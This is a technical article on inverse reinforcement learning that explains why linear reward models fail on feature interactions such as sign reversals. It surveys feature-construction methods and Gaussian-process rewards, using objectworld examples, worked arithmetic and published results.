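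| | Colour 2 far (y = 0) | Colour 2 near (y = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour 1 far (x = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Colour 1 near (x = 1) | −2 | +1 |

Being near colour 1 alone gives −2 points, but being near both colours gives 1 point. Being near colour 2 alone has no effect. The interaction contrast is 1 + 2 − 0 + 0 = 3, and the reward is −2x + 3xy, where x is 1 near colour 1 and 0 otherwise, and y is the same for colour 2.

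As with the driver and the police, this is a sign reversal, so no pair of weights ranks the four situations correctly.

Choi and Kim supplied many more features than these two. For every colour and every distance up to the width of the grid, they included a feature that is 1 when the nearest object of that colour is closer than that distance. A 32 by 32 grid with four colours has 128 such features. A weighted sum of these features can represent any function of the distance to each colour, but it can't represent the interaction between colours 1 and 2.

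Suppose someone knew the true rewards and fitted the closest weighted sum by least squares, with the four situations equally common. This is not an IRL method, because an IRL learner sees behaviour and has no access to the rewards, but it illustrates the limits of the linear form. Each weight is the average of the feature's two effects:

colour 1: (−2 + 1)/2 = −0.5
colour 2: (0 + 3)/2 = +1.5.

The average reward is −0.25, so the constant is −0.25 + 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.75. The fitted reward is therefore 0.75 for "colour 2 only" and 0.25 for "both". An agent following the fitted reward would choose "colour 2 only", which is worth 0, over "both", which is the best place on the grid.

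The fit is off by 0.75 in all four situations. No other weighted sum has a smaller maximum error. Adding the four errors with the signs of the interaction contrast (two plus, two minus) always gives 3, so at least one error must be 0.75 or larger in size.

### How the weight depends on the data

Now suppose that colour 2 is near with probability p, whether or not colour 1 is. The least-squares weight on colour 1 averages its two effects in those proportions:

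(1 − p)(−2) + p(1) = 3p − 2.

The weight is −1.4 at p = 0.2 and +0.4 at p = 0.8. It changes sign at p = 2/3, which is also the reversal point of the true reward. By the same reasoning, the weight on colour 2 is 3q, where q is the probability that colour 1 is near. The table shows the fitted rewards for q = 0.5.

| Situation | True reward | Fit at p = 0.2 | Fit at p = 0.5 | Fit at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
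| Neither | 0 | −0.30 | −0.75 | −1.20 |
| Colour 1 only | −2 | −1.70 | −1.25 | −0.80 |
| Colour 2 only | 0 | 1.20 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Both | +1 | −0.20 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

The fit at p = 0.8 correctly ranks "both" highest. Where the agent can easily reach a "both" square and stay there, it loses nothing by following this fit. But in a grid with no objects of colour 2, the agent has to choose between "colour 1 only" and "neither". The fit ranks "colour 1 only" higher, so the agent stands next to colour 1 and loses 2 points at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total discounted loss from staying there forever is 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 points.

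The fit at p = 0.2 instead makes the agent prefer "colour 2 only" to "both", so it loses 1 point per step wherever both are available. More data from the same environment doesn't correct either fit, and only makes the learner more certain of a weight that is wrong for other environments.

In IRL, the expert's choices also affect how often each situation appears in the data. Suppose an expert chooses among the four situations with probabilities proportional to the exponential of the true reward. The expert then picks "both" about 56% of the time, "colour 1 only" 3%, and each of the other two 21%, so the expert is near colour 1 in 59% of choices and near colour 2 in 77%. Ziebart and colleagues' maximum entropy method matches those two percentages by giving colour 1 a weight of +0.36 and colour 2 a weight of +1.19.

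Regression on the same four situations gave colour 1 a weight of −0.5. The weight learned from the demonstrations has the opposite sign because the expert avoids colour 1 where it does harm, so the harmful cases are rare in the demonstrations. The maximum entropy model then predicts that the expert will choose "colour 1 only" 14% of the time, about five times the true rate.

### Why matching the expert's totals can fail

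Abbeel and Ng's guarantee assumes a linear reward. If the reward contains an interaction between features, a learner can match the expert's feature expectations exactly and still get less reward than the expert.

Suppose the expert spends half its time near both colours and half near neither, perhaps because it has to cross empty ground between good spots. Suppose a learner instead spends half its time near colour 1 only and half near colour 2 only.

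| | Share of time near colour 1 | Share of time near colour 2 | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 |
| Learner | 0.5 | 0.5 | (−2 + 0)/2 = −1 |

The learner matches the expert on both features but earns 1.5 points less per step. If these shares hold at every step, the total loss is 15 points at a discount factor of 0.9.

In objectworld, this is the largest possible loss for two policies with the same feature expectations. The best weighted sum is off by 0.75 in every situation. It undervalues the two situations the expert visits and overvalues the two the learner visits, so the errors add up to 1.5.

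The maximum entropy principle reduces the loss but doesn't remove it. If all four situations are equally easy to reach, a learner following the principle spends equal time in each. This matches the expert's shares, and the learner earns an average of −0.25 per step.

Matching works when only one pattern of behaviour produces the expert's totals. For example, if the expert is always near both colours, a learner can match the totals only by always being near both colours too. Matching can fail only when the expert divides its time between different situations, so that the totals no longer show which features occurred together.

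### Why the error can hide in training

Suppose that in the training environment, every square near colour 1 is also near colour 2. Being near colour 1 is then always worth +1, so the linear reward r = x is correct on every square, and no number of expert demonstrations there can provide evidence against it. But the same reward is wrong by 3 points on a square that is near colour 1 and not near colour 2.

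Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, as with the lawn weights in the courtyard. Amin and Singh (2016) distinguished two kinds of ambiguity in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Representational unidentifiability covers changes of scale and added constants, which never alter the agent's choices in their setting. Experimental unidentifiability arises when two rewards explain the behaviour in the observed environment but would lead to different behaviour in another.

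A maze illustrates the problem. Suppose an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. This could be because only x is rewarding, or because a square y on one of the shortest paths also carries a smaller reward. After the walls are rearranged, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11. This rules out the first explanation and puts a lower bound on the reward at y. If the agent stays where it arrives and its discount factor is 0.9, y must be worth at least 0.9⁷ times as much as x, or about 48%.

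Amin and Singh also ran simulations on 10 by 10 grids, where one square had a reward of 10, five had 1 and the rest had none. They tried 100 random mazes one at a time, with several settings of a standard IRL method. Even the best combination left an average error of more than 5 on the worst square. But they proved that a learner with complete control over the environment's dynamics can find every state's reward to any chosen precision, up to scale and a constant. The number of environments it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

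Learners rarely have that much control, and later results require less. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), recent work has shown that demonstrations in just two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity if the expert's choices follow a maximum entropy model. But in practice, a learner can only find a reward under which the experts are approximately optimal. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example of a learned reward under which the experts in two environments are nearly optimal, yet using it in a third environment loses about 4.81 points of true value. This happens even though the first two environments differ enough for perfect data to identify the reward exactly.

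These results concern learners that can give each state, or each state and action, its own reward. Demonstrations from a second environment can show that a linear learner's reward has the wrong form. If colour 2 accompanies colour 1 everywhere in one objectworld and is absent from another, the learner needs a positive weight on colour 1 to fit the first set of demonstrations and a negative weight to fit the second, so no single weight fits both.

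A different type of data can also help. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out how much ambiguity about the reward remains after people compare trajectories, and notes that combining data sources may remove some of it. In objectworld, the expert could compare "colour 1 only" with "neither" in a preference query, even if "colour 1 only" never occurs in the training environment.

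### Mistaking a missing interaction for human error

Preference queries can mislead a linear learner in another way. Suppose a person who never makes mistakes compares pairs of squares that differ only in whether colour 1 is near. The person always chooses the square near colour 1 when colour 2 is near both squares, and always chooses the other square when colour 2 is near neither. If colour 2 is near both squares in 80% of the questions, 80% of the answers favour the square near colour 1.

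A learner that fits a linear reward with the Bradley–Terry model can't use colour 2 to explain the difference, because colour 2 has the same value in both squares and so cancels out. It gives colour 1 a weight of ln 4 ≈ 1.39 and treats the other 20% of the answers as errors. If colour 2 is near in half of the questions, the fitted weight of colour 1 is 0, and the model gives each answer a probability of 50% even though the person is perfectly consistent.

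*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy et al., 2018) studies a related problem with a robot arm that learns from physical corrections and whose objective is a weighted sum of features. In the paper's example, a person pushes the arm because she wants it to stay farther from her body. The robot has no feature for that distance, but it does have one for the arm's distance from the table, which the push also changes. The usual learning rule adjusts each weight in proportion to the change in its feature, so the robot wrongly learns to move closer to the table.

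Their method estimates how well the robot's model explains each push. It uses a parameter β, which multiplies the objective in the exponential model of human choice. At β = 0 the person acts at random, and as β grows the person's actions come closer to perfect. After a push u, the robot calculates the smallest push u* that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and estimates

β = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

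where k is the number of dimensions of the push. A mostly sideways push is an inefficient way to lower the arm, so it gives a small β. The robot then infers that the person probably wanted something else, and changes its weights less. When 12 people corrected a real arm, β was significantly higher for corrections to features the robot had than for corrections to features it lacked.

The method also worked when the robot learned during the task. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, had 12 people correct the robot under both learning rules. The robot that estimated β ended significantly closer to the intended behaviour when the correction concerned a missing feature, and the two rules performed about equally well when the robot already had the feature. Estimating β only reduces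 the changes to weights unrelated to the correction, so the robot still doesn't learn the missing preference.

A low β can mean that the model is wrong or that the person was careless. In the 2020 experiments, people showed the robot how to carry a cup while avoiding a laptop, and the robot had a feature for the laptop. One good demonstration gave a best estimate of β = 100, but all 12 together gave an estimate of about 1 because two of them came too close to the laptop.

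A robot can also be too confident in a model that lacks a relevant feature. Bobu and colleagues warn that if the known features explain the input fairly well, the robot can mistake the gap in its model for "slight noise in the human input". They saw a stronger version of this when people tried to keep a cup away from their bodies and the robot had no feature for distance from the body. Some of the paths from one starting position also avoided a laptop, and the robot confidently concluded from one such path that the laptop was what mattered. Other people's paths ignored the laptop, and the robot's confidence fell once it considered all 12 demonstrations.

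Bobu and colleagues tested missing features but not missing interactions. A missing interaction is mathematically a missing feature, the product xy, which is usually correlated with x and y. In objectworld with four equally common situations, the correlation between xy and x is 0.58. If colour 2 is near 80% of the time, the correlation rises to 0.82. So when the harmful cases are rare, colour 1 alone can stand in for most of the missing product, and a check based on β is less likely to detect the problem.

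### A benchmark with a strong interaction

In June 2026, the documentation of econirl, a Python package for estimating rewards from behaviour, reported a test in which the true reward contained an interaction that the linear methods couldn't represent. The environment in econirl's *Abstract MDP 4* (2026) has 24 states and three actions, and each action leads at random to one of four possible next states. One action always earns 0. For the other two, the reward is

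u = 1.0·φ₀ − 0.8·φ₁ + 2.5·φ₀φ₁.

Every method received φ₀ and φ₁ but not their product. The data consisted of 300 simulated sequences of 50 choices each, made by an agent with a discount factor of 0.95.

The effects of both features reverse within the range of the data. One more unit of φ₁ changes the reward by −0.8 + 2.5φ₀, which is zero at φ₀ = 0.32. For each of the two actions, φ₀ is below that value in 8 of the 24 states and above it in the other 16. One more unit of φ₀ changes the reward by 1.0 + 2.5φ₁, which is zero at φ₁ = −0.4. Only one of the two actions has φ₁ below that value, in 9 of the 24 states.

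The benchmark measures choice error, which is the distance between the estimated and true choice probabilities, and regret, which is the true value lost by using the learned model.

| Method | Choice error | Regret in the original environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ten methods with a linear reward | 0.104–0.128 | 0.97–1.13 |
| Four methods with a neural-network or tabular reward | 0.020–0.022 | 0.03–0.04 |
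| Behavioural cloning (copies choices, learns no reward) | 0.018 | 0.02 |
| GLADIUS (neural network, then a linear reward) | 0.038 | 1.16 |

The ten linear methods include standard econometric estimators and maximum entropy IRL, and nearly all have a choice error close to 0.10. This is about five times the choice error of the flexible methods, but the linear methods' regret is roughly 25 to 40 times as large. An analyst who checked only how well a linear model predicted choices could therefore underestimate its regret.

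GLADIUS gives the clearest evidence that the linear form causes the loss. Its neural network predicts the agent's choices well, but the method then converts what it has learned into a weighted sum of the two features. The resulting reward has as much regret as the methods that were linear from the start.

The benchmark also changed the environment after learning. A typical linear method had a regret of 0.97 in the original environment, 0.97 after a change in payoffs, 0.90 after a change in the transitions and 0.64 after a penalty on one action. Regret was substantial throughout, but unlike in the objectworld example, changing the environment did not increase it. An overview page, econirl's *Simulation Studies*, nevertheless describes the effect of omitting the interaction as "a small behavioral miss, a larger counterfactual one", where "counterfactual" refers to the changed environments.

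The benchmark also doesn't show whether flexible rewards transfer better, because it recalculated the best policy after each change only for the linear rewards and kept the flexible methods' old policies fixed. Those fixed policies had a regret of about 71 after the penalty on one action, but so did the true optimal policy when econirl held it fixed too.

The results come from software documentation and a single randomly generated environment, and the three replications only drew new data from that environment. The developers also deliberately made the interaction larger than either main effect so that its effect on regret would be visible. They note that a weaker interaction would narrow the gap, and that without one the linear methods recover the reward. A regret near 1 therefore shows how poorly linear methods can do when the interaction is strong, but it doesn't show how often real preferences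 contain one that strong.

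## Can adding features rescue the weighted sum?

A weighted sum can represent any reward if the designer adds the right features. The objectworld reward is −2x + 3xy, so a learner given xy as an extra feature can fit it exactly with fixed weights. Finding such a feature is hard because there are so many candidates. Researchers have searched for useful combinations automatically, supplied polynomial terms, and asked people to teach the missing features.

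### One feature for every state

On a finite set of states, every reward is linear in some list of features. Give each state its own indicator, a feature that is 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else, and use the state's reward as the weight:

r(s) = Σ r(sᵢ)·1[s = sᵢ].

Only one term is non-zero in any state, so the sum always returns the correct reward, even if the reward contains interactions or reversals. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee then applies with no approximation error. Whether a reward is linear therefore depends on the list of features as well as the person's preferences.

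However, indicators prevent the learner from applying what it learns about one state to others. A 32 by 32 objectworld needs a weight for each of its 1,024 squares. By Abbeel and Ng's formula, learning them takes about ten times as many demonstrations as learning weights for the 128 distance features. The weights are also tied to locations. Suppose the square in row 5, column 7 is near both colours in the training grid, so its weight is 1. In a new grid the objects are somewhere else, but the agent still heads for row 5, column 7. If the state also records where the objects are, every square of the new grid is a new state, and the learner has no weight for any of them.

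Features are useful because they discard most of this detail. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to inverse reinforcement learning, gives the example of storing a car's average speed instead of its location at every time step.

A compromise is to use one indicator for each combination of feature values, which works in any grid and can represent every interaction between features. Two yes/no features need only four indicators. But Choi and Kim's 128 features place each of four distances in one of 33 bands, which allows 33⁴, or about 1.19 million, combinations. Ten training grids have 10,240 squares in total, so they cover less than 1% of the combinations.

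### Counting the conjunctions

A conjunction is a yes/no feature that is 1 when several conditions all hold, such as "near colour 1 and not near colour 2". Atomic features are the ones supplied at the start, and composite features are built from them. A conjunction can include each atomic feature, include its negation or leave it out, so M atomic features allow up to 3^M conjunctions. This count includes the empty conjunction, which is always 1 and acts as a constant. The limit is 9 for two features, 59,049 for ten and about 10⁶¹ for 128.

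The scheme also covers features with more than two levels. *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that a designer can convert them into a larger number of yes/no features. For example, a speed setting with ten levels becomes ten yes/no features.

A weighted sum of the 2^M conjunctions without negation can represent every function of M yes/no features, so a learner doesn't need all 3^M conjunctions. Those with negation are redundant because "not y" equals 1 − y, which makes "x and not y" equal to x − xy. *Online Discovery of Feature Dependencies* proves a related result for value functions, which predict total future reward. Its algorithm starts with yes/no features, adds combinations of them wherever prediction errors persist, and eventually performs as well as any non-linear function of the same features could.

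Allowing negation can make the list of conjunctions much shorter. The condition "none of these ten features is present" is a single conjunction with negations. Without negation, the same condition takes 1,024 terms, because (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − x₁₀) expands into one term for every subset of the features. Feature construction is practical when a short list of conjunctions is enough, but the learner has to find that list from behaviour alone.

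### Building features with a tree

Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) proposed a way to do this in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, FIRL, starts with no composite features and alternates between two steps.

1. It finds a reward for every state that makes the demonstrated actions optimal. Many rewards do, so it chooses one that the current composite features fit as closely as possible.
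2. It grows a regression tree that predicts this reward from the atomic features. Each branch of the tree tests one atomic feature, so the path to each leaf is a conjunction. The leaves become the composite features for the next round.

Arora and Doshi describe the goal as the smallest tree whose features keep the reward consistent with the demonstrations. For the objectworld reward, the ideal tree first tests whether colour 1 is near. If it isn't, the reward is 0. If it is, the reward is +1 when colour 2 is also near and −2 when it isn't. This tree has three leaves and doesn't use the other 126 atomic features. Because the leaves depend only on atomic features, Levine and colleagues could apply a learned reward in any new environment where those features are defined.

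FIRL needs demonstrations that are close to optimal, because its first step treats the demonstrated actions as correct. Suppose the expert mistakenly walks up to an isolated object of colour 1. The algorithm then searches for a reward that makes this the best move, and the tree may need extra branches to separate that place from similar ones. Some of the resulting features describe the expert's mistakes rather than the expert's preferences.

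The tree is also an inefficient way to represent effects that simply add up. Every state falls into exactly one leaf, so only one composite feature is active at a time. If five yes/no features have separate effects, a weighted sum needs five weights, but a tree may need 32 leaves, one for each combination.

### Choi and Kim's search over feature lists

Choi and Kim removed the restriction to one active feature by letting conjunctions overlap. Their method starts with a prior distribution over possible lists of composite features, then uses the demonstrations to infer which lists are most plausible. The prior generates a reward as follows.

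1. A biased coin toss for each atomic feature determines whether the reward can depend on it at all.
2. A random procedure called the Indian buffet process assigns atomic features to composite ones. The first atomic feature joins a random number of composite features, α on average. The m-th joins each existing composite feature with probability n/m, where n is the number of atomic features already in it, and then starts α/m new ones on average.
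3. A fair coin toss for each assignment determines whether the atomic feature appears as it is or negated.
4. Each composite feature receives a random weight, and the reward is the weighted sum.

The designer doesn't have to choose the number of composite features in advance. For M atomic features, the expected number is α(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M), which is about 5.4 when α = 1 and M = 128. However, each atomic feature joins α composite features on average, so without the first step the conjunctions in this example would average more than 20 conditions each. The coin tosses in the first step keep the conjunctions short by removing most atomic features from the reward.

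The method then compares a candidate reward with the demonstrations. It assumes that the expert chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(η·Q(s,a)), where Q(s,a) is the total discounted reward for taking a and acting optimally afterwards. A larger η means that the expert picks the best action more reliably. If the expert takes an action that is poor under a candidate reward, that reward becomes less plausible but isn't ruled out, so the method can tolerate mistakes that would distort FIRL's tree.

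Choi and Kim could not check 10⁶¹ conjunctions one by one, so they used Markov chain Monte Carlo, which explores the possibilities through a long series of small random changes. On each pass, the algorithm can change which atomic features are in use, which ones are negated and which composite features they belong to. It also proposes new composite features and a small shift to each weight. It always accepts a shift that makes the reward more plausible, and it has a 50% chance of accepting one that makes the reward half as plausible. Accepting some worse shifts lets it move away from a feature list that is better only than similar lists.

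The search takes a lot of computation. With 128 atomic features and four composite ones, a pass involves up to 1,284 decisions, and the method must solve the planning problem again to evaluate any change to the reward. After many passes, it estimates the reward by averaging the sampled rewards. To show people which features it found, it uses the most plausible sample, because feature lists of different lengths can't be meaningfully averaged.

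### Reading the learned reward

On a 32 by 32 objectworld, Choi and Kim's method found four composite features, whereas FIRL produced 21.

| Composite feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Near colour 1 and near colour 2 | 8.61 |
| Near colour 1 and not near colour 2 | −11.53 |
| Near colour 1, not near colour 2, and less than 9 squares from colour 3 | −7.29 |
| At least 9 squares from colour 3 | 0.51 |

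The top two rows both include closeness to colour 1, with a positive weight when colour 2 is near and a negative weight when it isn't. Each composite feature has one fixed weight, so the reward is still linear in the composite features. But the effect of the atomic feature "near colour 1" now changes sign depending on whether colour 2 is near.

The other two features are partly spurious because colour 3 plays no role in the true reward. Adding up the weights in each situation shows how much these features matter.

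| Situation | True reward | Learned reward, colour 3 less than 9 squares away | Learned reward, colour 3 farther away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither colour, or colour 2 only | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Colour 1 only | −2 | −18.82 | −11.02 |
| Both colours | +1 | 8.61 | 9.12 |

Both columns of learned rewards put the situations in the right order. The overall scale doesn't affect the agent's choices, but the ratio of the penalty to the bonus does. The true penalty for "colour 1 only" is twice the bonus for "both". The learned penalty is about 2.2 times the bonus when colour 3 is less than 9 squares away, and about 1.2 times when it is farther away. The third feature therefore seems to correct a penalty that was too small, using a condition unrelated to the true preference. An agent with no better option would also move away from colour 3 to collect the 0.51, although the true reward for doing so is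 zero.

Choi and Kim tested the method on ten random training grids, with 20-step demonstrations, and on ten new grids for each training grid. Its expected value difference was smaller than FIRL's. It performed about as well as Levine and colleagues' later method, which learns a non-linear reward without listing any composite features. When the demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time, Choi and Kim's method outperformed both, which they suggested was because it models expert mistakes.

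The test suited the method because the true reward was built from two conjunctions of atomic features that the learner already had. In general, someone still has to supply atomic features that cover everything the reward might depend on.

### Boosted features

Boosting builds new features from the learner's errors. In a 2007 method by Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, the learner fits a weighted sum, plans the best path under it, and trains a classifier to distinguish the states on that path from those on the expert's path. The classifier becomes a new feature, the learner refits the weights, and the cycle repeats. If the classifier is a decision tree, each new feature can represent interactions between the original features.

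Levine and colleagues tested boosting with trees of depth 5 on a simulated highway with many irrelevant features. It mispredicted 27.2% of the expert's actions, compared with 27.0% for a plain weighted sum and 22.9% for FIRL. The trees could build interactions between features, but the method had no way to discard irrelevant features.

Levine and colleagues then started the boosting from a single relevant speed feature and used the trees to add the others. The error fell to 24.1%, and the car's average speed matched the expert's exactly. But the car sometimes sped in the right lane, which the expert's driving style ruled out. Boosting had matched the total for speed without learning where speeding was acceptable. Levine and colleagues tried several settings for boosting, but they had developed the competing method and chose the environment.

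### Polynomial features

Conjunctions are a poor fit for a robot whose state consists of continuous quantities such as angles and velocities. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) uses polynomials instead. Its candidate features are the state variables, their squares and all their pairwise products. With d variables, this gives d + d(d+1)/2 candidates, or 14 for the four state variables of a cart that balances a pole.

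The products fix one failure of feature matching, because matching the averages of x, y and xy also matches how often x and y occur together. In the earlier objectworld example, the learner matched the expert's averages for x and y but still earned less reward. The average of xy was 0.5 for the expert and 0 for the learner, so matching it too would have prevented this. But quadratic terms can't represent preferences that depend on three features at once, as in the shirt example, where the best colour depends on whether the jacket and trousers match.

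Too many candidate features can lead the learner to fit noise, so Baimukashev and colleagues select a subset. Under the maximum entropy model, the log-probability of a trajectory is a weighted sum of its feature totals plus a constant. They estimate the probability of each demonstrated trajectory from how common its states are in the data, then score each candidate by how well its total alone predicts the log of that estimate. They keep the highest-scoring features and learn the weights with maximum entropy IRL.

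*Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, 2024) extended the candidate features to third-order terms and tested the method on four simulated walking and running robots. In both papers, the demonstrations came from a policy trained on the true reward. The table gives the average true reward of the learned policies. The first three tasks are from the quadratic version and the last four are from the third-order version.

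| Task | State variables only | Hand-picked features | Selected polynomial features | Policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −468 | −214 | −217 | −157 |
| Cart and pole | 8 | 93 | 455 | 500 |
| Acrobot (two-link arm) | −500 | −500 | −135 | −74 |
| Ant | 1,681 | 1,095 | 2,236 | 1,970 |
| Hopper | 1,222 | 975 | 2,110 | 2,901 |
| Walker | 1,157 | 1,233 | 3,108 | 4,242 |
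| Cheetah | 4,923 | 4,991 | 5,514 | 6,806 |

The selected features worked better than the plain state variables in every task, although the Ant scores varied so much between runs that the difference there could be due to chance. Selection mattered most for the cart and pole, where using all the quadratic candidates scored only 115. On the other two small tasks, using all the candidates worked about as well as selecting among them.

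People could edit the four robots' rewards, which used only 10 to 20 features. Changing one weight in the Cheetah's reward raised its average speed from 0.12 to 0.17 or lowered it to 0.09, though speeds varied widely within each setting.

These results show that polynomial features help, but they provide little evidence about sign reversals. The pendulum's true reward, for instance, is minus the sum of the squares of angle, speed and torque, so each variable has a curved effect that doesn't depend on the other two.

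Scoring candidate features one at a time is also risky when they interact. Baimukashev and colleagues acknowledge that their selection step "does not account for interactions between features". They leave interactions to the later step that learns the weights, but that step can only use the features already selected.

In Objectworld, choosing features by their correlation with the reward can discard an essential one. Suppose the four situations are equally common and the selector has access to the true rewards, which is easier than the real problem. The correlation with the reward is 0.69 for y, 0.66 for xy and −0.23 for x, so a selector that keeps the best two candidates drops x. But the true reward is −2x + 3xy, which depends on x and has no separate y term. The best fit with y and xy gives both "neither" and "colour 1 only" a reward of −1, so the agent cannot tell a harmless square from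 the worst one.

### Features that people teach

Another option is to have people teach the missing feature directly. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) introduced the feature trace, in which a person moves a robot from a state where the feature is high to one where it is low. To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, the person starts with the robot's arm above the laptop and moves it away.

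A trace is much more informative than a single label. The feature should be higher at the earlier of any two states, so a trace with 21 recorded states provides 210 comparisons. A neural network learns from these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, which here predicts which of two states has the higher feature value.

By default, all traces start at the feature's highest value and end at its lowest. Training therefore also treats any two starting points, or any two end points, as a tie and pushes the predicted probability for that pair towards 50%. Ten traces of 21 states give 2,100 ordered pairs and 90 ties.

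Once the person has taught every feature, the robot learns a weighted sum of them from ordinary demonstrations. It can also ask for a new feature during a task. In the earlier work on physical corrections, the robot learned less from a push when β was low, meaning that the known features explained the push badly. In the newer method, the robot responds to a low β by asking for feature traces, then uses the original push to set the new feature's weight.

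Bobu and colleagues compared this approach with a neural network that learned the reward directly from raw states. On a robot arm with seven joints, rewards learned with taught features usually generalised better. The advantage was less clear when novices taught the features in simulation.

A taught feature helps with a sign reversal only if it combines closeness to colour 1 and closeness to colour 2, as "near colour 1 but not colour 2" does. If the person teaches the two separately, the learner gets x and y again, and the weighted sum still can't represent their interaction. The person therefore has to notice that the combination matters before teaching it.

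The same applies if a language model proposes the features from a description of the task. In the driver example, adding the atomic feature "number of police cars in sight" still leaves speed with a single fixed effect. Adding a combination, such as "speed when police are in sight", allows the effect of speed to reverse when police are present. A designer who suspects a reversal may therefore need to ask the model explicitly for combinations.

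### A feature learned from preference queries

People may find it easier to compare behaviours than to name a missing feature. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) learned an extra feature from answers to preference queries. They started with four hand-coded features of simulated driving: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading, and avoiding collisions. They added a fifth, the output of a small neural network that received the car's lateral position, heading, speed and distance from another car. They trained the network and all five weights to predict which of two trajectories a person preferred.

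Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 queries chosen based on their earlier answers, then a standard test set of 75. For each driver, Katz and colleagues trained the model 40 times on 70 of the first 100 answers and used the other 30 to pick the five best networks. The learned feature improved average accuracy on the test set by between 2% and 21% for 14 of the 15 drivers. The exception was the driver whose answers the hand-coded features already predicted best. The best trajectories were almost identical for nearly every driver with hand-coded features alone, but varied from driver to driver with the learned feature.

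This reward is only formally linear. The network can approximate any continuous function of its four inputs, so the fifth feature can contain almost all of a non-linear reward. The designer can still read the other four weights, but has to plot the network's output to see how the fifth feature affects the reward.

The accuracy gains also don't show that the drivers' preferences contained interactions, because the network could improve predictions just by fitting better curves to single features. For one driver, the learned feature peaked sharply when the car pointed straight down the road, which is a curved effect of heading alone. It was also highest just to the left of the other car, and equal in front and behind. That symmetry came from the inputs, since the distance between two cars doesn't indicate which one is ahead. When Katz and colleagues added an input that showed whether the gap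 along the road was growing or shrinking, the learned feature was higher in front of the other car than behind it.

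## How is a non-linear reward learned?

A non-linear learner keeps the same features but replaces the weighted sum with a more flexible function, r(s) = g(φ(s)). Like a linear learner, it can learn from demonstrations or preference queries. But a flexible function can fit the same evidence in many ways, so the learner needs a criterion for choosing among them. The main options for g are Gaussian processes, neural networks and decision trees.

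### A prior over reward functions

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. For any finite set of situations, it treats the rewards as jointly Gaussian, and a formula called the kernel gives the covariance between each pair. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine and colleagues used the kernel

k(x, x′) = β exp(−½ Σ λᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²).

Here x and x′ are the feature values of two situations, β sets the overall variance, and λᵢ is the relevance of feature i. If λᵢ is zero, situations that differ only in feature i must have equal rewards, while a large λᵢ lets their rewards differ freely.

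The demonstrations contain actions but no rewards, so the algorithm has to infer the rewards and the kernel together.

1. It picks a set of inducing points, which are the feature values of every state in the demonstrations and of some random extra states. The unknown rewards at these points form a vector u.
2. It fills in the reward of every other state with the Gaussian process's average prediction, r = K_ru K_uu⁻¹ u. The matrices K contain the kernel values between states, so an inducing point has more influence on states that resemble it.
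3. It calculates how probable the demonstrated actions are under r. As in maximum entropy IRL, the probability of action a in state s is exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), where Q(s,a) is the expected total reward after taking a, and V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a).
4. It adjusts u, β and every λᵢ together to maximize, up to a constant,

log P(actions | r) − ½ uᵀK_uu⁻¹u − ½ log|K_uu| + log P(β, λ).

The first term measures the fit to the demonstrations. The second penalises giving different rewards to situations that are similar under the kernel. The third favours kernels that strongly correlate the rewards of different points, which lowers the relevance of features that aren't needed to represent the reward. The last is a prior on the kernel's parameters.

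To see why this model can represent a sign reversal, put an inducing point at each of the four objectworld situations. The vector u can then hold 0, 0, −2 and +1, and the prediction at those points returns exactly these values. Before any data arrive, the interaction contrast has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance

4β(1 − e^(−λ₁/2))(1 − e^(−λ₂/2)).

This variance is zero only if β is zero or one of the two features is irrelevant. Otherwise the contrast can have any size and either sign, whereas a weighted sum of the two features always makes it zero.

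The table shows the sum of the second and third terms for two sets of rewards, with β = 1 and a relevance of 4 for colour 1. Higher values are better.

| Rewards for neither, colour 2 only, colour 1 only, both | Colour 2 has relevance 4 | Colour 2 has relevance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, −2, +1 (colour 2 matters) | −2.8 | −44.8 |
| 0, 0, −2, −2 (colour 2 doesn't matter) | −3.6 | +0.3 |

The algorithm has to raise the relevance of colour 2 if the demonstrations call for a reversal, but otherwise it scores better by lowering it. Lowering relevances too far leads to a degenerate solution in which every reward and every relevance shrinks to zero and the third term grows without limit. Levine and colleagues therefore added a penalty on points whose rewards are almost perfectly correlated under the kernel, and a separate penalty, Σ log(1 + λᵢ), that keeps most relevances small.

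### Cost and local optima

With n inducing points, building the matrix K_uu takes time proportional to n² times the number of features, and inverting it takes time proportional to n³. The algorithm repeats both at every step of the search. Using all 1,024 squares of a 32 by 32 grid instead of 128 of them would make each inversion take about 512 times as long. In principle, the number of points only has to match the complexity of the reward, so two well-placed points are enough for a reward with two constant regions. But the locations of those regions aren't given in advance, so the algorithm needs more points to find them.

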